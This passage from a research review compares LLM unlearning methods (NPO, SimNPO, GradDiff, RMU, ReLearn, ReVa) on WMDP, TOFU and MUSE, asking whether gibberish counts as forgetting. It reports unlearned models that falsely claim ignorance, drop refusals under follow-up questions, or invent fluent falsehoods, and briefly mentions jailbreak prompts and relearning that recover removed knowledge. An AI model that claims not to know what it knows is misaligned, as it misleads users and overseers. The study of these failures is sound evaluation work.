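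### Reruns that disagree

Ju and colleagues also reran the standard methods as baselines on both biosecurity and cybersecurity. Tang and Khanna (*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, 2026) tested GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO on the cybersecurity questions and took RMU's scores from its published release. Each cell below gives WMDP accuracy followed by MMLU accuracy, both as percentages.

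| Method | Biology, Fan and colleagues | Biology, Ju and colleagues | Cyber, Ju and colleagues | Cyber, Tang and Khanna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65 / 59 | 63.6 / 57.7 | 44.7 / 57.7 | 44.0 / 58.1 |
| Gradient ascent | – | 24.0 / 26.9 | 26.6 / 23.0 | – |
| GradDiff | – | 24.0 / 26.9 | 24.6 / 25.5 | 26.2 / 48.6 |
| NPO | 26 / 44 | 24.7 / 23.3 | 24.9 / 25.8 | 33.1 / 53.1 |
| SimNPO | 26 / 48 | – | – | 28.9 / 52.6 |
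| RMU | 32 / 57 | 24.7 / 23.0 | 26.6 / 23.0 | 28.2 / 57.1 |

MMLU scores range from 23 to 53 per cent for NPO and from 23 to 57 per cent for RMU. The original model's scores agree to within about 2 points across all three papers, so differences in the starting model or scoring software can't explain ranges this wide. The choice of subject, biosecurity or cyber, doesn't explain them either, since Ju and colleagues' baselines collapsed on both.

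The training settings are the likeliest cause, but the papers describe them in very different detail.

| Setting | Fan and colleagues | Ju and colleagues | Tang and Khanna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Zephyr-7B-beta | Zephyr-7B-beta | Zephyr-7B-beta |
| Forget data | Plain biosecurity texts | Own method: queries with an unwanted and a safe response | WMDP protocol, which uses texts |
| Learning rate | $2.5\times10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$ | Baselines: OpenUnlearning defaults; own method: $10^{-4}$ | – |
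| Retain weight $\lambda$ | 5 | Baselines: OpenUnlearning defaults; own method: 3 | 1 by default |
| Steps | 125 | Baselines: OpenUnlearning defaults; own method: 300 | – |
| Source of RMU's scores | – | Rerun under the original protocol | Published release |

A dash means the paper reports no value for the experiment. The learning rate, retain weight and steps in the first column apply to NPO and SimNPO.

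### The collapsed baselines

In Ju and colleagues' cybersecurity results, gradient ascent and RMU have the same accuracy on WMDP, MMLU and neighbouring subjects, to a hundredth of a percentage point. In their biology results, gradient ascent and GradDiff match in the same way. Two models that still chose an answer to each question individually would be very unlikely to match so exactly over more than 15,000 questions. The most likely explanation is that both collapsed models in each pair answer every question with the same letter, which would give them identical scores.

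The same baselines also did badly on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, which suggests that the cause was not specific to WMDP. On the 10 per cent split with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Ju and colleagues report a model utility of 0.00 for GradDiff, 0.03 for NPO and 0.00 for RMU. Tang and Khanna, who tuned each of their base methods, report 0.54, 0.67 and 0.66 for the same methods on a Llama-3.1 model of the same size.

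Training for more steps or at a higher learning rate is one possibility. Under AdamW, 125 steps at a rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ move a weight by at most about 0.0006, while 300 steps at TOFU's usual rate of $10^{-5}$ could move it by up to 0.003, about five times as far. Ju and colleagues report the number of steps and the rate only for their own method, which trains added matrices that can use a much higher rate than the full weights.

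The format of the forget data could also matter. If the baselines trained on questions with short answers instead of papers, the forget loss would act on text much closer to the test. If the unwanted answers were themselves letters, gradient ascent would suppress the letters that MMLU also uses, which would help explain a model stuck on one letter. RMU's result would need a separate explanation, because RMU steers activations and was run with its original protocol.

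RMU can also fail if $c$ is too large or $\alpha$ too small. Steering the activations on the forget texts then also changes the activations on everything else, and the later layers can no longer use them. Ju and colleagues cite work showing that this kind of steering depends strongly on the choice of layer and the steering strength. They could check their result by scoring the published RMU model with their own evaluation software. If it got about 57 per cent on MMLU, the problem would lie in how they trained their version.

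The collapse of RMU also weakens the argument that updating only a few layers protects the model, provided Ju and colleagues followed the original protocol as they report. It makes their ranking of methods hard to trust as well, because they compare their own method mostly with models that no longer work.

### NPO before and after the last points of forgetting

Fan and colleagues found that NPO produced more forgetting than RMU, scoring 6 points lower on biology. Tang and Khanna found less forgetting with NPO, which scored 5 points higher than RMU on cybersecurity. Both ended with working models. A larger retain weight should weaken forgetting, but Fan and colleagues used the larger weight and got more forgetting, so the retain weight can't explain the difference by itself. The subject, the learning rate, the number of steps and NPO's $\beta$ could each explain it.

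The biology and cybersecurity results may come from different stages of the same trade-off. In the biology test, NPO removed 98 per cent of the original model's margin over guessing and lost 15 points on MMLU. In the cybersecurity test, it removed 57 per cent and lost 5 points. SimNPO shows the same pattern, removing 98 per cent in biology with a loss of 11 points and 79 per cent in cybersecurity with a loss of about 5. Plotting MMLU against WMDP accuracy throughout each run, rather than comparing only final scores, would show whether these points lie on one curve.

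The earlier estimate of subject-specific forgetting gives similar rankings in both papers, despite their different stopping points:

| Method | Biology, Fan and colleagues | Cyber, Tang and Khanna |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 31 | 15 |
| SimNPO | 26 | 12 |
| GradDiff | – | 12 |
| NPO | 21 | 8 |

RMU ranks first and NPO last on both biosecurity and cybersecurity, with SimNPO in between. The cybersecurity figures may understate RMU's lead, because the published RMU model had also unlearned biology. Its 1-point loss on MMLU therefore came from removing two subjects, while the other methods removed only one.

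GradDiff does as well as SimNPO on cybersecurity, which is surprising because its forget loss is unbounded. It had the lowest WMDP accuracy of the three likelihood-based methods, 26.2 per cent, and still scored 48.6 on MMLU. In the other rerun of GradDiff on the same model and subject, MMLU fell to 25.5. Gradient ascent with a retain loss can evidently avoid collapse if the settings are suitable and the run is short enough.

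Tang and Khanna rank the methods by the harmonic mean of raw MMLU accuracy and forgetting, which they scale from 0 at the original accuracy to 1 at chance. RMU scores highest at 0.677, followed by GradDiff at 0.640, SimNPO slightly behind at 0.633, and NPO at 0.551. But a model that guesses on every question would still score 0.40, because it would get 25 per cent on MMLU by chance. Scaling MMLU accuracy from 0 at chance to 1 at the original model's accuracy would put GradDiff and SimNPO level at 0.81 and RMU clearly ahead at 0.90.

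Tang and Khanna's method adds a loss that pushes the model's internal representations of forget texts away from those of retained texts. Adding this loss to SimNPO lowered cybersecurity accuracy from 28.9 to 26.0 per cent and MMLU from 52.6 to 52.2. Adding it to GradDiff raised MMLU from 48.6 to 53.0 per cent at nearly the same WMDP accuracy. With NPO, WMDP accuracy fell less, from 33.1 to 31.8 per cent, and that run also used half the usual retain weight. Running plain NPO with the same halved weight would show how much of the improvement came from the added loss.

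### Settings that do not transfer

Even a careful rerun can fail if it uses settings from another benchmark. For SimNPO on WMDP, Fan and colleagues used a retain weight twenty times the highest they tried on TOFU or MUSE, and a learning rate at most half as high. A user who kept the TOFU values would take larger training steps with far less protection for the knowledge the model should keep.

Tang and Khanna needed similar adjustments across their own experiments. They weighted GradDiff's forget loss at 0.01 for MUSE Books, 0.4 for TOFU and 1 for MUSE News, a hundredfold range. For SimNPO, they set $\beta$ to 1.5 on TOFU and 0.05 on MUSE News. The lower value makes SimNPO close to length-averaged gradient ascent.

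RMU's results also vary with the model and the number of authors it has to forget. In Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's TOFU runs with Llama-2-7B-chat, model utility was 0.62 after forgetting two authors but 0.02 after forgetting ten. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, it was 0.56 after forgetting two and 0.59 after forgetting ten. The larger model's failure is as complete as the one on WMDP in Ju and colleagues' rerun.

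These differences make it risky to apply any of the published WMDP settings to a newer model. All three comparisons used Zephyr-7B-beta, following the benchmark's original protocol, and a current model would differ in size, training and knowledge of the subject. A developer would have to search for new settings without a retrained model as a guide. The developer could choose settings by WMDP and MMLU accuracy instead, but would then need to evaluate the final model on separate questions that were not used in the search.

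## Does incoherent output count as successful forgetting?

A collapsed model that answers every WMDP question with the same letter scores about the same as one that has forgotten only biosecurity. On TOFU, a model that only repeats the word "always" no longer reveals what an author's parents did for a living. Whether such a model has forgotten successfully depends on the purpose of the unlearning.

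### Four standards and four replies

Someone who asks for unlearning could have any of these standards in mind:

- **Withholding:** the model does not produce the target text.
- **Equivalence:** the model behaves like one that never trained on the text.
- **Concealment:** an observer cannot tell what the developer removed.
- **Usefulness:** the user gets a usable and truthful reply.

One TOFU question asks for the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, and the training answer is that he is a civil engineer. Ju and colleagues use this question to illustrate their method, which trains the model to give a polite refusal. The table compares a shortened version of that refusal with three other replies.

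| Reply | Withholding | Equivalence | Concealment | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "always always always" | Met | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| "He is a dentist." | Met | Met if the retrained model also invents answers | Met | Failed, because it is false |
| "I don't know." | Met | Met if the retrained model admits ignorance | Met if the model says the same about other strangers | Met if the knowledge is really gone |
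| "I'm unable to provide personal details." | Met | Failed | Failed if the model answers this question about other authors | Partly met: readable, but the stated reason is untrue |

The refusal's reason is untrue because the model still gives the same kind of detail about the authors it was meant to remember.

Equivalence and usefulness conflict whenever the retrained model would make up answers, and it probably would. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested Zephyr-7B on about 1,200 open-ended biology questions from WMDP before any unlearning. It refused or expressed uncertainty on only 1.85 per cent of them, although it gets about a third of the multiple-choice versions wrong. A model that lacks the knowledge but otherwise behaves like Zephyr would therefore mostly make up answers.

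### The case for accepting gibberish

The argument for counting gibberish as successful forgetting is that unlearning aims to keep the model from producing certain content, and gibberish does not contain that content. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to dispute a premise.

The premise about the aim is most plausible for dangerous knowledge. A developer who wants to deny help to an attacker loses nothing if the attacker gets gibberish, and has no particular reason to care how a retrained model would have replied. Zhang and colleagues grant that gibberish and excessive "I don't know" answers "may be tolerable" to someone who only wants to prevent undesirable content, but they consider the same answers definitely unsatisfactory if the goal is to imitate the retrained model.

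Zhang and colleagues cite Yao and colleagues (2023) for the observation that gradient ascent leads to repeated words and unusually low diversity. They describe that earlier method as combining gradient ascent with a KL term on retained text and training on an uninformed replacement answer, which gave the model some direction on how to reply.

A gibberish reply withholds the content, but it is poor evidence that the model has lost it. *ReLearn* tested this on KnowUnDo, a set of GPT-4-written questions and answers that imitate sensitive real-world material. Storing the parameters in bfloat16 instead of float16 lowered the measured rate of forgetting by 9.7 per cent for gradient ascent and 18.2 per cent for NPO. A jailbreak prompt lowered it by 5.0 and 9.1 per cent respectively. Most of the completions were still unreadable, but some contained private information.

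### Damage to harmless questions

A model never trained on the content would answer fluently, so incoherent output shows that the unlearned model doesn't match it. Someone who only wants the content withheld can accept that mismatch. Damage to unrelated answers is harder to dismiss because it affects every user.

*ReLearn* measures forgetting, retention and fluency on KnowUnDo with Llama-2-7B-chat. A reply counts as forgotten if it covers less than 30 per cent of the key entities in the reference answer, or if a second model judges that it contradicts that answer. It counts as retained if it covers more than 30 per cent and does not contradict the reference. GPT-4o rates fluency from 1 to 5. The last row is the paper's own method, which trains the model on deliberately vague answers to many rewordings of each question instead of using gradient ascent.

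| Method | Forgetting rate | Fluency, forget questions | Perplexity, forget questions | Retention rate | Fluency, retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.02 | 4.90 | 8.60 | 0.98 | 4.99 |
| Ascent + retain loss | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.33 | 0.06 | 1.39 |
| NPO + retain loss | 0.99 | 1.12 | 1.46 | 0.45 | 3.76 |
| NPO + KL | 0.82 | 4.65 | 27.08 | 0.35 | 4.75 |
| ReLearn | 0.88 | 4.94 | 13.23 | 0.74 | 4.99 |

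Gradient ascent produced gibberish on nearly everything, even with a retain term in the loss. NPO with a retain loss produced gibberish on forgotten questions but mostly readable replies to retained ones. NPO with a KL term was fluent on both but lost nearly two thirds of the retained knowledge, so many of its fluent replies must have been wrong or evasive.

A user could easily miss that kind of damage, whereas gibberish would have warned them that something was broken. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, by Zhou, Qiang and colleagues, gives an example from a model that had unlearned TOFU's 5 per cent split with NPO. The model was asked for a novel by Evelyn Desmet, a retained author who wrote "Crimson Horizon", and it replied "The Last Refuge". In the paper's runs, NPO reduced model utility from 0.76 to 0.11.

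But a model can produce gibberish on forgotten questions and still answer others well. In one ablation on the same TOFU split, Ju and colleagues removed the term that trains the model to refuse and kept the ascent term, the retain loss and the restriction on updates. The replies to forgotten questions then had a word overlap of 0.00 with the intended refusal. Even the original model's ordinary answers have an overlap of 0.07, so these replies were almost certainly gibberish or empty. Recall of the retained answers was still 0.92, compared with 0.98 before unlearning. The objection about collateral damage therefore applies much less to this model.

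### Fluent falsehoods

Defenders of incoherent output can also argue that a fluent, fabricated answer may do more harm than gibberish. Gu and colleagues asked unlearned models about Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of severe cardiovascular risks. The RMU model invented a description of the drug, while the NPO model repeated abnormal tokens. A patient might act on the invented description but not on the tokens. Gu and colleagues conclude that a fabricated answer misleads users more than an admission of uncertainty does.

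If a person asks a company to delete a true fact about her, and the model then states a false one with equal confidence, she may be worse off than before. TOFU can't measure this harm because the authors it describes are fictitious, so nobody is harmed if the model calls a civil engineer a dentist. The benchmark's target is a model that invents such details freely, which is reasonable for a statistical comparison but doubtful for a privacy request.

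However, this only makes gibberish preferable to invention. "I don't know" avoids both the nonsense and the falsehood, provided that it is true.

### What the usual metrics reward

Researchers who pick a metric also pick one of the four standards, often without mentioning it. TOFU's forget quality measures equivalence, and it can fail gibberish as badly as a test can fail anything. In Ju and colleagues' runs on Forget05 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model collapsed under gradient ascent and got a forget quality of $1.94\times10^{-119}$. With 200 questions per model, that is the lowest p-value the exact test can return:

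$$\frac{2}{\binom{400}{200}}\approx1.94\times10^{-119}$$

The binomial coefficient counts the ways to divide 400 ranked truth ratios between two models. Only two of these divisions place all of one model's truth ratios above all of the other's, and the collapsed and retrained models matched one of them. The original model, which had not unlearned anything, scored $6.54\times10^{-13}$, equivalent to a gap of about 0.38 between the distributions, compared with 1 for the collapsed model. By this measure, the original model was closer to successful unlearning than the collapsed model, which produced gibberish.

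The model that Ju and colleagues trained to refuse politely also failed the forget-quality test, scoring $1.39\times10^{-6}$, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.27. Because the test uses only prewritten answers, a model can fail on answers it would never give. NPO passed with 0.088, although its model utility was only 0.10.

MUSE's two memorization scores measure whether a model withholds the content it was meant to forget, so a model that outputs only junk scores better than the retrained model on both. That model can still fail PrivLeak, another MUSE metric, for the same behaviour.

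Multiple-choice tests can miss a broken ability to answer, even MMLU, which researchers report alongside WMDP to catch this problem. Gu and colleagues tested released checkpoints of Zephyr-7B that had unlearned WMDP's biology texts with these four methods. They measured MMLU accuracy, the number of correct free-form answers to questions about the world, and how often the model followed instructions on a commonsense test.

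| Model | MMLU accuracy | Correct free-form answers | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.5% | 1,591 | 99.0% |
| RMU | 57.5% | 1,597 | 98.4% |
| SimNPO | 49.5% | 1,332 | 95.4% |
| NPO | 43.7% | 53 | 0.0% |
| GradDiff | 42.6% | 53 | 0.0% |

The model unlearned with NPO kept 56 per cent of the original model's margin over guessing on MMLU but only 3 per cent of its correct free-form answers. This is because the evaluator compares only the probabilities of the letters A to D. If a junk token has a probability of 0.999, "B" has 0.0004 and the other letters have less, the evaluator records B, but a user would see the junk token. A 15-point drop on MMLU, which looked like a moderate loss in the WMDP results, can therefore come from a model that no longer answers questions.

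Which method collapses depends on the model. On a second model, with eight billion parameters, it was SimNPO. The SimNPO model's MMLU score fell only from 63.8 to 55.8 per cent, but its correct answers fell from 1,720 to 39. The NPO model still gave 519 correct answers and followed instructions 76 per cent of the time.

NPO's loss is bounded, so an unbounded loss can't be the reason it collapses. Gu and colleagues give that explanation in an appendix, where they say NPO inherits the unbounded loss from gradient ascent. Training settings, or the long drift that a bounded loss still allows, are more plausible causes.

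### Measuring coherence

Perplexity seems an obvious check for gibberish, but the KnowUnDo results show why it fails. Gradient ascent's replies have a perplexity of 1.33, far better than the original model's 8.60, because a word that has already appeared many times in a row is easy to predict. *ReLearn* therefore combines perplexity with two measures of vocabulary in a **linguistic score**. The paper writes it with sigmoid functions, which simplify to

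$$\text{LS}=\text{HM}\Big(\frac{1}{1+\text{PPL}},\ \frac{1}{1+B},\ \frac{H}{1+H}\Big),\qquad B=N^{V^{-0.165}}$$

where HM is the harmonic mean, PPL the perplexity, $N$ the number of words in a reply and $V$ the number of distinct ones. Brunet's index, $B$, is high for repetitive text. Honoré's statistic, $H$, rises with the share of words that occur only once. Since $H$ is at least $100\log N$, its term is close to 1 for almost any reply and hardly affects the result.

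Brunet's index detects repetition. A 30-word reply with 25 distinct words and a perplexity of 8.6 has a linguistic score of about 0.16, while a reply that repeats one word 200 times, with a perplexity of 1.33, scores about 0.015.

The linguistic score can also mislead by ranking more fluent output below less fluent output. On TOFU's 10 per cent split, GPT-4o rated fluency on forgotten questions at 3.76 for NPO with a KL term and 1.03 for gradient ascent, but their linguistic scores were about $2\times10^{-9}$ and 0.02 respectively. The NPO variant scored so low because its average perplexity exceeded a billion. A few broken replies probably dominated that average.

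Ratings of whole replies are slower to collect but easier to interpret. Three volunteers gave gradient ascent 4.94 out of 5 for forgetting, 1.04 for relevance and 1.02 for fluency. They gave ReLearn's method 4.30, 4.72 and 4.90. Gradient ascent's gibberish therefore ranks higher if forgetting is the only criterion. MMLU would not have revealed the incoherence, since gradient ascent's score fell only from 45.2 to 44.2 per cent.

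A reply can be fluent and relevant without being true or even informative. When ReLearn's ideal model is asked how fans can contact a person in the data, its reply is that they can use "conventional electronic communication channels". This doesn't reveal an address, but it also doesn't indicate that the model has none to give.

### When "I don't know" is untrue

Gu and colleagues call an unlearned model dishonest if it confidently reconstructs the forgotten knowledge, makes up a substitute, or claims ignorance and then abandons the claim when asked again. By this definition, a model can be dishonest by saying "I don't know" when it does know.

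Training the eight-billion-parameter model directly on refusals taught it to withhold some answers while keeping the knowledge. Its refusal rate on the biology questions rose from 5.9 to 15.0 per cent, but its accuracy on the multiple-choice versions fell only from 71.1 to 70.7 per cent.

Removing the knowledge first did not make the refusals stable. When Gu and colleagues trained an RMU model to refuse, it refused 63 per cent of the questions. They then asked, "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" The model refused and then gave a consistent second reply on only 26 per cent of all the questions. The check is also lenient, because a plain "yes" counts as consistent. A model that tends to agree with the user would pass even if its reply did not depend on whether it had the knowledge. Asking half the time whether the model is sure that it *does* know would expose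 this.

Their alternative, ReVa, starts from an RMU model and pushes its activations on forget text towards a direction associated with refusing instead of a random one. The researchers extract this direction by averaging the model's activations at the end of 20 unanswerable questions, such as how many neurons are in the brain of a particular John Smith. The resulting Zephyr model refused 61 per cent of the biology questions and gave a consistent second reply to 45 per cent of all questions. Its accuracy on WMDP was 31 per cent, and its MMLU score stayed within a point of the original model's.

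In a longer test with reworded follow-up questions, ReVa's refusal rate fell from 64 per cent in the first round to 25 per cent in the fifth. Most of the knowledge appears to be gone, so many of the later answers are probably made up. When RMU was not applied first, ReVa had almost no effect, with a refusal rate of about 2 per cent and accuracy still near 65 per cent.

Multiple-choice tests can make a model look honest when it is not. Gu and colleagues added a fifth option, "I don't know", and the eight-billion-parameter model unlearned with NPO chose it 71.0 per cent of the time. When they replaced the text of that option with a sentence such as "I like the weather in California", the model still chose it 71.1 per cent of the time, which shows that it favoured the letter E regardless of the option's text.

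They also shuffled the options, so that a model guessing at random would pick the added one 20 per cent of the time. The model unlearned with NPO then chose "I don't know" in 19.2 per cent of cases and the irrelevant sentence in 17.7 per cent. The original model chose them in 9.9 and 3.7 per cent of cases, so it rarely answered "I don't know", but the meaning of the added option did affect its choices.

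### Training towards a chosen reply

Losses that lower the likelihood of an unwanted reply don't specify a replacement. Specified-response unlearning supplies one. For every forget question, Ju and colleagues had another language model write a safe reply that briefly explains why the question falls within the protected category, then refuses to answer and offers a broader topic instead.

The ablations on Forget05 show what the safe-reply and ascent terms each contribute. The last column measures word overlap with the chosen reply.

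| Version | Extraction strength | Recall of retained answers | Overlap with chosen reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Full method | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Without the ascent term | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Without the safe-reply term | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.00 |

The model trained without the ascent term gave the intended refusal most faithfully, and a user who saw only the replies would have rated it the best version. But the answer it was supposed to forget was still almost fully extractable. Training without the safe-reply term removed the answer, but the model apparently stopped giving sensible replies.

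The full method only partly achieves both aims. With an overlap of 0.48, replies can still differ considerably from the intended one, and increasing the weight on suppression reduced the overlap from 0.77 to 0.45. Extraction strength was zero at every suppression weight they tried, so the lower weights gave a more faithful refusal without visibly weakening suppression. In these runs, they did not test whether the refusal survives a follow-up question like those Gu and colleagues asked.

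A chosen refusal is also conspicuous by design, because it opens with a statement that the question concerns protected information. Anyone could identify the forget set by asking for the father's profession of all 200 TOFU authors and noting which questions the model refuses.

### What an observer can detect

Gibberish fails at concealment for the same reason, and a detection study suggests that the traces of unlearning extend well beyond the forgotten questions. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) used NPO and RMU to remove WMDP knowledge from four chat models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. They then trained a small classifier to tell whether a reply came from a model's original or unlearned version, using replies split evenly between WMDP and MMLU questions. They tested it on replies to new questions from both sets and to everyday chat prompts, where guessing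 would be right half the time.

For NPO on Zephyr-7B, the classifier was right 99 to 100 per cent of the time on all three kinds of prompt, because the unlearned model's replies to all of them had deteriorated. RMU was harder to detect. On Zephyr, accuracy was 91 per cent for WMDP questions but only 54 per cent for MMLU questions. On the largest model, Yi-34B, the corresponding figures were 94 and 96 per cent, even though an RMU reply to an MMLU question could look normal to a reader. Classifiers that used the model's internal activations instead of its text were nearly always right, but outsiders can read the activations only if the developer releases the weights.

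The classifier needs labelled replies from both versions of the model, which an outsider may not have. For RMU, detectors trained on the activations of one model often worked on another. One trained on Zephyr was 99 per cent accurate on Yi-34B, but one trained on Llama-3.1-8B did no better than chance on Qwen2.5-14B.

Chen and colleagues went beyond detecting that a model had been through unlearning and used its next-token probabilities to identify what it had forgotten. They measured typical values for prompts about the removed subject and for other prompts in a version of Zephyr unlearned with NPO, then used these values to sort prompts given to other unlearned models. They sorted more than 70 per cent correctly on a balanced mix of the two kinds. Prompts were easiest to sort for NPO models, because these models responded to removed subjects with unusually confident predictions.

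An attacker with an open-weight model could use incoherent output to find the removed subject and then fine-tune the knowledge back in. In a privacy case, the incoherence would suggest that a particular person had asked for deletion, which that person may have wanted to keep private.

However, the study compares each unlearned model with the original, but testing equivalence requires comparing it with the retrained model. A retrained model would also differ from the original, at least on questions about the removed text, and a classifier might detect that difference too. High accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that a method left more traces than perfect unlearning would. Training the same classifier to distinguish unlearned from retrained TOFU models would show how much of the signal comes from the unlearning method. It would also show whether a fluent but wrong answer hides the forget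 set as well as the comparison of the four replies suggests.
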